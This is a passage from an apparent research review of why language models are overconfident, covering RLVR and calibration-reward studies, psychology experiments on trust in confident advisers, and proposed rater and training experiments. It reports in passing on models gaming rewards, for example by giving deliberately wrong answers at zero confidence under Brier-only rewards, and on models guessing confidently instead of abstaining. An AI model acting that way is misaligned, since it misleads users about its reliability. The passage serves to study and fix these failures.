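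$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The KL divergence here is the model's excess log loss on the target data. If it is 0.01 nats, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Similar collision probabilities do not guarantee a small divergence, since a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split have the same collision probability.

In their experiments, three of four instruction-tuned models repeated survey answers too often, with typical collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough fine-tuning on human answers, all four came close to it. On programming problems, some models began with too little variety and others with too much, and training moved both groups toward the target. So post-trained models don't always have too little variety, and log loss can correct an error in either direction.

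Training on artificial examples can teach a model to match a requested distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw numbers from 24 families of mathematical distributions. The error fell by a median factor of two to four on 12 families not used in training and on new settings of the familiar ones. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, though some became worse at arithmetic reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean matching a requested distribution. A model could do this perfectly and still be overconfident about facts, because no prompt specifies how often its answers are wrong.

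Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than the developers' assistants on standard tests of ability, and about as well as the base models they came from. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single response may fundamentally conflict with covering a distribution, in which case developers might need separate models for the two jobs. For factual questions, asking the model to describe its uncertainty may avoid the conflict. On 100 opinion-survey questions, GPT-4o's error was 0.46 when researchers combined its answers in the roles of 100 different people, but 0.22 when they asked it once for the distribution of public opinion. A model that gives its best answer and accurately states its confidence, such as 60%, is right more often than one that samples from its forecast, and it still tells the reader how uncertain it is. Rewards based on the Brier score, covered in *Overconfidence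 in models trained without raters*, train models to make such statements.

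## Overconfidence in models trained without raters

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and nobody judges its tone, so models should not be overconfident after this training if overconfidence depends on raters. Several groups have measured models' confidence before and after RLVR and found the models overconfident both times. The evidence that overconfidence does not require raters is therefore stronger than the evidence that RLVR increases it.

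### Token confidence during RLVR

Ma and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on math problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its positive calibration error, which isolates overconfidence by covering only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These two figures match the paper's averages over five math benchmarks, although its text attributes them to AIME24, a set of competition problems. On AIME24 alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

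Ma and colleagues measure token confidence over the whole response, including the reasoning, and define it as the product of all the token probabilities. But that product would be close to zero for a long solution. Even at 0.98 per token, 500 tokens give about 0.00004. Their averages near 0.9 suggest that they used some per-token average instead. Such an average measures how predictable the model's wording is rather than how likely its answer is to be right, so the rise is clearer evidence of sharpening than of overconfidence.

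| Average over five math benchmarks | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| *Token confidence* | | |
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| *Stated confidence* | | |
| Accuracy | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Only one of the four calibration errors in the table rose. ECE fell on both measures as accuracy rose by about 11 points, and the positive error of stated confidence fell too. The positive error of the other confidence measure rose, but the increase is hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, the positive error is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, yet after training it was 0.362 and ECE was 0.248. The researchers probably divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins, not by all answers. If so,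 confidence exceeded accuracy by more within those bins after training, but fewer answers may have fallen into them.

The decline in AUROC is easier to interpret. After training, both kinds of confidence were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence was barely better than chance.

Qwen3-8B was already a finished assistant before RLVR, and its developer's post-training may have included people's preferences. Any effects of those preferences would have been present when RLVR began, so this is not a clean test of training without raters.

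### What the final token measures

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, measured a narrower kind of token confidence, the probability of the single token that gives the model's decision, such as "B" or "unsafe". It compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on three sizes of Qwen3. Training used 500 commonsense questions or 500 content-moderation cases, again without a KL penalty. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the smallest and largest models.

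| Model and task | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, commonsense | 67.5% / 0.299 | 68.6% / 0.074 | 73.7% / 0.244 |
| 8B, commonsense | 80.5% / 0.168 | 81.3% / 0.060 | 83.8% / 0.148 |
| 1.7B, moderation | 82.2% / 0.162 | 83.7% / 0.035 | 87.8% / 0.122 |
| 8B, moderation | 81.8% / 0.173 | 88.1% / 0.039 | 88.8% / 0.107 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than GRPO in all 12 comparisons, which included two test sets outside the training data. GRPO also lowered ECE in all 12, but mainly by raising accuracy. In the first row, accuracy rose by 6.2 points and ECE fell by 5.5, so confidence must have stayed near its maximum.

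The result for supervised fine-tuning fits the account in the previous section, since log loss on the correct label is a proper scoring rule. But the fine-tuned models differed from the GRPO models in more than their training method, because they gave their decision immediately instead of reasoning first.

Two further experiments suggest that the reasoning strongly affects the decision. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the models before GRPO and found that the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of them. They also replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to the opposite decision. The model then switched its decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave the new decision a probability close to 1.

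The decision token therefore mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to A in 60 of 100 samples and to B in the other 40, and each time the model assigns 99% probability to the letter it has just argued for. Its token confidence is 99%, but its sampling confidence is 60%, which may be well calibrated. High token confidence after a chain of reasoning is weak evidence that a model is overconfident in any other sense.

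Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that RLVR cannot repair calibration because the starting model produces no calibrated samples to reinforce. These models do lack such samples, but having them would not have helped much, because a reward for correctness is the same for a right answer whether its token had a probability of 60% or 99%.

Their remedy trains the decision token separately, toward certainty when the decision is right and toward an even split among the options when it is wrong. For the smallest model on commonsense questions, this cut ECE from 0.244 to 0.160 at the same accuracy. The training target itself causes some of the remaining overconfidence. With two options and an accuracy of 80%, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 90%, because wrong decisions pull the token's probability down only to 50%.

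### Stated confidence after RLVR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran a cleaner test. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no preference training, and used no KL penalty. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had found to bias forecasts. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often had good reason to be unsure.

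One run rewarded only correct answers. In the other, the model also wrote a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward was

$$R = a-(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, and the method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The table shows results on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other benchmarks of facts, math, science and common sense.

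| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other benchmarks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The base model's stated confidence was already much too high before any preference training, which is the most direct evidence that overconfidence does not require raters. Raters might still have influenced the model indirectly if its pretraining text contained answers from earlier chatbots. The ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA may be inflated, because the grader required an exact match and a base model that follows instructions poorly can lose points for format. But a language model graded most of the other benchmarks more leniently, and the ECE there was still 0.40.

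After RLVR, the figures match those of a model that gives 100% confidence for every answer. Such a model would have an ECE of 0.37 at 63% accuracy and 0.46 at 53.9%, with an AUROC of 0.5. The base model's average stated confidence can't have been above about 93% in either column, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. RLVR therefore raised stated confidence by around 7 points or more on both HotpotQA and the other benchmarks. ECE still fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence raised ECE.

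That increase, from 0.40 to 0.46, is less reliable than it looks. The base model wrote its confidence as part of a requested format, whereas the RLVR model completed a sentence about its confidence that the researchers added after its answer. When they asked the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other benchmarks was 0.39, about the same as the base model's. In two assistants trained the same way, ECE outside HotpotQA barely changed, staying at 0.48 for OLMo 2 7B and rising from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. However, a second run from the Qwen2.5 base model, on math problems, raised ECE from 0.45 to 0.49. RLVR consistently failed to correct overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, but worsened it only in some models and with some prompts.

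The RLVR model's token probabilities still carried some information about which answers were right that its stated confidence did not convey. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens was as overconfident as its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC was 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's.

The calibration reward taught a model to express doubt. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLVR model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25%. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward and not the prompt. The benefit was uneven on unfamiliar tasks. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR's ECE was 0.30, higher than RLVR's 0.09. Both models were right about 91% of the time on that task, so RLVR's constant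 near-certainty was almost correct.

### The incentive that remains

Even without raters, right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing over abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep inventing facts after post-training because developers optimize them for tests scored this way.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors begin in pretraining, before any such test. In their analysis, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the usual scoring doesn't reward declining.

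"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes an example that shows the limits of explaining overconfidence by grading incentives. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Each reply sounded sure, but because the dates differed, the model's sampling confidence was evidently low. A grading incentive can explain why a model answers rather than abstains, but not why its samples would agree or why it would claim to be 99% sure.

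*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the analysis names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but does not separate them empirically. Experiments that change only the scoring rule come closer to separating them. In *KARL* (2026), training with right-or-wrong rewards made models more accurate on factual questions but eliminated abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. No rater took part in this training, so the scoring rule by itself can change how often a model guesses.

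Penalizing errors can also make models abstain too much. When the rewards in *KARL* were 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, models often learned to abstain on every question. A model that starts out more likely to be wrong than right on most questions learns early in training to abstain, and once it stops answering, it produces no right answers for training to reinforce.

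A right-or-wrong reward doesn't score stated confidence. The RLVR model of Damani and colleagues wrote no confidence numbers during training, so any change in them must be a side effect of learning something else. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then asked for its confidence with a prompt that forbade it to abstain. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the other datasets, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for ordinary RLVR. Rewarding abstention therefore changed confidence numbers that the reward never scored. Learning to guess could plausibly push the same numbers up, although a single run with one abstention reward is weak evidence.

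In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models state a confidence with every answer and tested a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Of the eight rewards in the main comparison, this one produced the most overconfident model in nearly every setting, even though it favored neither high nor low confidence. If the model states its confidence after its answer, the answer has already determined the reward, so training does not push the confidence up or down on average. Any change would then come from noise, clipping or updates to parameters that the model also uses for its answers. The correctness reward may also have simply left the starting model's high confidence in place, while the other seven rewards corrected it.

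### Does calibration cost accuracy?

If developers could calibrate a model only by making it less accurate, they would have to accept overconfidence in accurate models, even those trained without raters. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. They proved that when a model is overconfident and its confident responses are right more often than its less confident ones, a training step that raises accuracy works against one that lowers calibration error.

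The proof holds the accuracy target fixed while the model improves, so it overstates the conflict. Suppose a model's average confidence is 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. At 50% accuracy, its overall average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60%, the overconfidence falls to 31 points even though average confidence rises to 91%.

Penalizing excess confidence can also conflict with improving accuracy. If the penalty applies to the whole response, training can reduce it by making confident responses rarer, and those are more likely to be right. Ma and colleagues therefore use separate rewards in their method, DCPO. The reward for correctness changes only the reasoning and the answer, and the other reward changes only the confidence number that follows.

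Damani and colleagues proved that their combined reward creates no such conflict at its optimum. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, and the expected reward is then

$$p-p(1-p)^2-(1-p)p^2=p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model gains by finding the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability honestly. The theorem describes the best policy but does not guarantee that limited training will reach it.

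The correctness term is essential. With the Brier score alone, the expected reward for an honest report is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero both for an answer that is certain to be right and for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero.

Tan and colleagues worked out in general which rewards avoid this problem and tested them mainly on Qwen2.5 3B. The table gives accuracy on the hardest questions in three datasets.

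| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone (negative) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7% | 29.2% | 19.2% |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score changes the expected reward for an honest report to $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. On such questions, the model earns more reward by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. In the HotpotQA data, accuracy accordingly fell by more than half on hard questions but by only 10 points on easy ones.

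The second row shows the reward that Damani and colleagues proposed. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, it lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points in any of the ten combinations of dataset and difficulty. It was slightly worse in nine of them, so it probably does reduce accuracy a little. The hybrid in the last row satisfies every condition for a safe reward, yet it lost about 13 points on hard DeepMath problems, which is a reason not to rely on theory alone.

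The same paper connects these rewards to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. In an exam with threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so that answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 75%, for example, an error costs 3 points. Tan and colleagues imagine a model taking such an exam at every threshold, answering wherever its stated confidence $c$ exceeds $t$. If each exam has weight $2(1-t)$, the total is

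$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$$

for a right answer and

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-c^2$$

for a wrong one. These are exactly the rewards in RLCR. A developer can therefore view the Brier-based reward as a repair of the grading incentive, one that penalizes guessing at all levels of caution at once.

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they ran RLCR themselves. It scored 56.5% on their five math benchmarks, against 60.4% for ordinary GRPO and 60.8% for DCPO. Much of the gap to GRPO may come from the prompt, because the GRPO model scored only 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. DCPO also had to state its confidence but was more accurate than RLCR, with almost the same ECE (0.128 against 0.139).

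Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It measures the distance between the model's stated confidence and a target halfway between its success rate on the question and the correctness of its answer. On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the target is 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right does best by always stating 80%.

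The advantage of decoupling also depends on the setup. Removing it from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. But when Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, the model matched RLCR's accuracy but had a higher ECE (0.08 against 0.03 on HotpotQA). Some implementations lose accuracy and others lose hardly any, as one would expect if the trade-off came from the details of training rather than from calibration as a goal.

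### What raters could still add

Models can be overconfident without raters. A base model with no preference training stated far too much confidence, and training it on checked answers raised its stated confidence to the maximum. A KL penalty isn't necessary for overconfidence either, since none of these runs used one.

Overconfidence in models trained without raters does not rule out that raters contribute to overconfidence in chat models, just as lung cancer in people who never smoked does not show that smoking is harmless. A model that already claims 100% confidence in every answer also can't be used to test whether raters would raise its stated confidence, because that confidence can't go any higher. When stated confidence is below that limit, the reward can affect it. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, policies stated less excessive confidence when the reward model no longer gave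 higher rewards for high stated confidence.

None of these RLVR studies measured hedging, the form of confidence that raters see most directly. Their tasks had short answers that a program could check, and the models stated their confidence as a number only because the researchers asked for one. Chat models also give medical advice, summarize documents and explain historical events. No program can grade those answers, so most of the reward comes from the judgments of people or of models standing in for them. A preference for confident-sounding answers could have much of its effect on these tasks, and RLVR experiments would not detect it.

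## Experiments on the raters

Showing raters which answers are correct should weaken their preference for confident wording if they use tone to judge accuracy, but not if they just like direct prose. Psychologists have run similar tests with human advisers and witnesses, and several recent studies have tried parts of this test on language models.

### Confident advisers with and without a track record

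Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) describes a study that was apparently an early version of this research. The advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident one.

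Price and Stone attributed this to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The students' other answers support this explanation. They judged the overconfident adviser more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct predictions they thought the adviser had made. Simply liking bold forecasts would not obviously change that estimate.

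Confidence can make people less credible when others learn they made an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this in two experiments on courtroom testimony, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four transcripts in which the key witness was either sure or unsure, and either did or did not make a mistake about when a thief had left a room. Students found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one if no mistake came to light, but less credible if one did. In the second, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident and at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness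 more credible. The mistake did not concern the accident, so an error on one point evidently lowered trust in the confident witness's other claims.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments that people assume confidence is a valid cue to accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match. That would explain why confidence helps some advisers and hurts others, and it suggests an experiment that directly varies the evidence people get.

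In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), participants estimated people's weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The adviser's stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the adviser was either right or wrong on five photographs in a row. In the first study, 184 people saw the true weight after each photograph, and the adviser's accuracy largely determined how far they followed the advice. The second study, of 377 people, varied the feedback. The table shows the adviser's influence (how far participants moved toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the initial gap) and ratings of the adviser's credibility.

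| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence: confident / unconfident adviser | Credibility: accurate / inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 / 0.63 | 4.34 / 2.69 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 / 0.54 | 3.35 / 3.06 |
| None | 0.93 / 0.60 | 3.34 / 3.40 |

Confidence significantly increased influence when feedback was costly or absent, but not when it was free, as the signaling argument predicts. Participants earned up to two lottery tickets per photograph for accurate estimates, so a financial incentive to be accurate did not stop them from following a confident adviser. Because every participant had this incentive, the study can't show whether it weakened the effect.

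Confidence also discouraged checking. Over five opportunities, participants bought feedback an average of 1.58 times (about 32% of the time) when the adviser was unconfident, but only 0.63 times (about 13%) when the adviser was confident. In the worked example on signaling, where answers are right 60% of the time, confident wording would lose 0.03 of reward on average if raters checked 32% of the time, but gain 0.05 if they checked 13% of the time. The analogy is loose, because participants learned about the adviser only after giving their final estimate, whereas a rater can check an answer before judging it.

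Confidence affected participants' behavior more than their ratings. When feedback was costly, confident advisers had more influence but did not get significantly higher credibility ratings. Developers train on raters' explicit judgments, so confidence may affect training data less than it affects people's decisions.

The preference for confidence may also depend on who the raters are. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was very certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, by contrast, people who enjoy thinking seemed to have a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. The two studies measured different traits, and developers can't use either result to decide which raters to hire.

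### From advisers to model outputs

A rater who compares two anonymous responses can mark down a confident error when she catches it, but she cannot hold it against the same system in later comparisons. The penalty for a caught error is therefore probably smaller than it is for a witness in a courtroom. However, when two responses contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, which may prompt the rater to check a claim she would not have checked if she had seen only one response.

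Raters may also have trouble learning from experience. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. With feedback on the correct answers, participants adopted the position of a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The study didn't vary the model's tone, so the results concern the effect of checking answers, not of confident language. They suggest that raters who never see the correct answers won't discover that a model is unreliable just by using it longer.

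In another of their experiments, people trusted model advisers more than human ones (83% versus 65%), so studies of human advisers may understate the problem. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders also used hedging terms about 40% more often than language models did, so an unhedged statement may stand out less when it comes from a model.

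Several studies have varied the tone of model outputs. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. They compared crowdworkers' error labels with their own, more careful ones. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and even with refusals removed, cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

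In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of AI explanations while keeping the content fixed, by swapping individual words such as "might" for "definitely". Each of 800 people read one explanation of a moral judgment, in a randomly chosen tone, and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
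| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people report fewer errors but did not significantly change their agreement or trust. The drop in reported errors fits the signaling argument, since raters who check less closely penalize fewer errors. The lack of a significant change in agreement or trust counts against it, because a tone earns no reward if it doesn't change raters' overall judgment. Some of the drop in reported errors may also be a drop in false alarms. The table must include explanations without errors, because people found errors in 58% of flawed explanations on average, well above every figure in the table. Moral questions are also a hard test of the argument, because readers have their own opinions and there is no answer key.

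More confident answers are not always more persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, gave 304 people answers that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed answers with medium confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief, and highly confident answers led fewer people to reverse their position.

Hedges can help readers and still lower their opinion of an answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) placed hedges on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on correct turns. Their estimate of how likely the hedged turns were to be correct fell by 17 points. A rater who scored responses by apparent correctness would therefore have penalized every one of these hedges, even though each correctly marked an error. *Why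 Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues with a similar result, in which first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate but left them less willing to act on the model's answers.

### A randomized checking experiment

A better test would vary tone, correctness and ease of checking in the same experiment. The experimenter would start with factual questions that have one verified answer and one plausible wrong answer, then write each answer in a plain, a hedged and an emphatic version. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a prompt for rewriting a response to match a target level of confidence, and a list of hedges with estimates of how confident each one sounds, which could both help with this. Language models supplied those estimates, so the experimenter should check them against people's ratings.

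The six responses to each question form 15 possible pairs. In nine, one response is right and the other wrong. In the other six, both give the same answer and only the wording differs. The two kinds of pair measure different things, because a rater who infers accuracy from tone can be swayed by that inference mainly when the answers differ. When she sees "Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra" side by side, tone can't help her choose the correct answer, because both responses give the same one.

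The experimenter would assign raters at random to three levels of checking:

- no answer key;
- a key that raters can open for each pair by giving up a small part of their pay;
- a key that is always visible.

Half the raters at each level would receive a flat fee. The others would also earn a bonus whenever they preferred a right answer to a wrong one. After each choice, raters would estimate, for each response, how many of 100 similar questions its source would answer correctly. Asking afterward avoids prompting them to think about accuracy before they choose.

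Raters may favor confident wording, or forgive hedged wording, because they infer accuracy from tone, like directness, or give credit when confidence matches the truth. The table shows the effect each reason would have on its own.

| Test | Inference from tone | Taste for directness | Credit for well-placed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong answer, no key | Sure wording gains | Sure wording gains | No net effect |
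| Right against wrong answer, cheap checks | Smaller gain | Same gain | No net effect |
| Same wrong answer, key visible | Even split | Sure wording wins | Hedged wording wins |
| Same right answer, key visible | Even split | Sure wording wins | Sure wording wins |
| Bonus for truth, no key | Gain stays or grows | Gain shrinks | No net effect |
| Estimate of source's ability, no key | Higher for sure wording | Equal | Equal |

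Paying raters for accuracy distinguishes two reasons they might prefer confident answers, inference and taste. A rater who believes that confident answers are usually right should rely on tone at least as much when paid for accuracy, because tone is her best clue. A rater who merely likes direct writing has a reason to set that preference aside. A developer who paid raters for accuracy without giving them a way to check answers could therefore strengthen the signaling incentive.

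Real raters will have mixed motives, but the design can estimate each one. Let $\ell_{\text{sure}}$ be the log odds that raters pick the right answer when it has the surer wording, and $\ell_{\text{hedged}}$ the log odds when it is hedged and the wrong answer is sure. The advantage of sure wording is

$$\tau=\frac{\ell_{\text{sure}}-\ell_{\text{hedged}}}{2}.$$

Suppose raters without an answer key pick the right answer 70% of the time when it sounds surer and 50% of the time when it is hedged. Then τ is 0.42. Suppose also that raters with the key, shown two wordings of the same answer, choose the surer one 60% of the time for right answers and 45% for wrong ones. The log odds of those choices are 0.41 and −0.20. Their average, 0.10, estimates the taste for directness, and half the gap between them, 0.30, estimates the credit for well-placed confidence. Subtracting the taste for directness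 from τ leaves 0.32 for inference, the part that the signaling argument depends on.

This calculation assumes that the motives are additive on the log-odds scale, that raters reward justified confidence as much as they punish misplaced confidence, and that taste matters equally whether or not the answers differ. Its advantage is that it uses the same units as a reward model. If τ were the same with and without a key, the inference version of the signaling argument would fail, although a taste for directness could still create a rater incentive. If τ were zero without a key, neither motive could have much effect.

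Detecting small effects would take a large study. In the worked example, confident wording wins 52.5% of otherwise even comparisons. An experimenter would need about 3,100 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the preference disappears when raters get the key would take about 6,300 judgments in each group, and more if each rater supplies many of them.

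Raters' decisions to check the answer key should be analyzed separately. Pairs in which the responses are both hedged, both plain or both emphatic would show whether confident wording discourages raters from checking, as it discouraged people from buying feedback in the 2013 study. The main analysis should compare raters by assigned group rather than by whether they checked, because people who choose to check may differ from the rest. Sah and colleagues give the same warning about their own data.

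### Length, real hedges and rater instructions

Adding "I'm not completely sure, but I think" makes an answer longer, and length alone may affect ratings. Swapping words instead of adding them, as Park and colleagues did, limits the difference in length. The experimenter could also add neutral phrases of the same length as the hedge to some unhedged answers and check whether they change the ratings.

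Outside the laboratory, hedged answers are usually less accurate than unhedged ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%. If we paired a hedged answer with an unhedged one at those error rates, with independent mistakes, and exactly one was right, it would be the unhedged one about 73% of the time. Raters who distrust hedges are therefore partly correct. The experiment gives right and wrong answers the same hedges, so it can separate this distrust from a dislike of errors.

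The ability estimates could also be biased. Hosking and colleagues showed some crowdworkers responses that belonged to a different question. The workers rated these responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Their general dislike of the responses had apparently affected their judgment of the facts. A rater who likes direct prose might likewise credit its source with more ability, and we would then mistake a preference for style for an inference about the source. The change in τ when raters get the key is therefore better evidence than their ability estimates.

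Raters' opposing preferences about uncertainty can also cancel out in the average. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes a science-news experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect on readers. Those who liked to hear about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed it, while those who disliked it found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt. Raters could be split in a similar way, so the experimenter should measure this preference beforehand.

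Written instructions may matter more than any of this. If a guideline tells raters to mark down vague answers, they may penalize hedges because they were told to, and they would do so even with the answer key. In the analysis above, this would look like the raters' own taste. Two sets of instructions from research on uncertainty show how much the wording can differ. *MetaFaith* (2025) asked raters which version of an assistant conveyed its uncertainty in a more helpful, informative and reliable way, and told them to ignore length. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also asked about helpfulness, but it added naturalness and warned that monotonous uncertainty language makes a response less natural. A response that rightly hedged every sentence could do well under the first set of instructions and lose points under the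 second.

The experiments should therefore also randomize the instructions raters receive. Some raters would be asked only to choose the better response, some to favor directness, and some to favor confidence that fits the evidence. A developer diagnosing its own models would add a group that receives its actual guidelines. If raters preferred confident wording only under those guidelines, rewriting them would be a cheaper remedy than giving raters better tools for checking responses.

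### From ratings to training

Even a large τ would show only that raters reward confident wording, not that training passes their preference on to the model. For example, Lamparth and colleagues' assistant kept its original level of verbalized confidence even though its reward model penalized hedges. The experiment would also not directly measure token confidence.

A finding that raters did not favor confident wording would rule out more. It would mean that the rater incentive was absent, at least for those raters and tasks. Any bias toward confidence in a reward model trained on their choices would then have to come from something else, such as how the model generalizes.

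## Experiments on training: varying the reward and the optimizer separately

A model is trained with one reward and one optimizer, so nobody can tell from the model alone which of them made it overconfident. An experimenter could separate their effects by training copies of the same model with each combination of several rewards and optimizers. This crossed design would also show whether training passes raters' preferences on to the model, which the rating experiment cannot show.

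### Five rewards from one checkpoint

Every run should start from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), after light supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training. At that point the model must hedge some answers and state less than full confidence in others, so that training has hedges to remove and room to raise the stated confidence. The model would answer factual questions with known answers and could not abstain, which keeps the grading incentive out of the comparison.

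The design uses five rewards:

- ordinary ratings, from raters without an answer key;
- neutralized ratings, in which tone has no bearing on which response wins;
- checked ratings, from raters who can always see the answer key;
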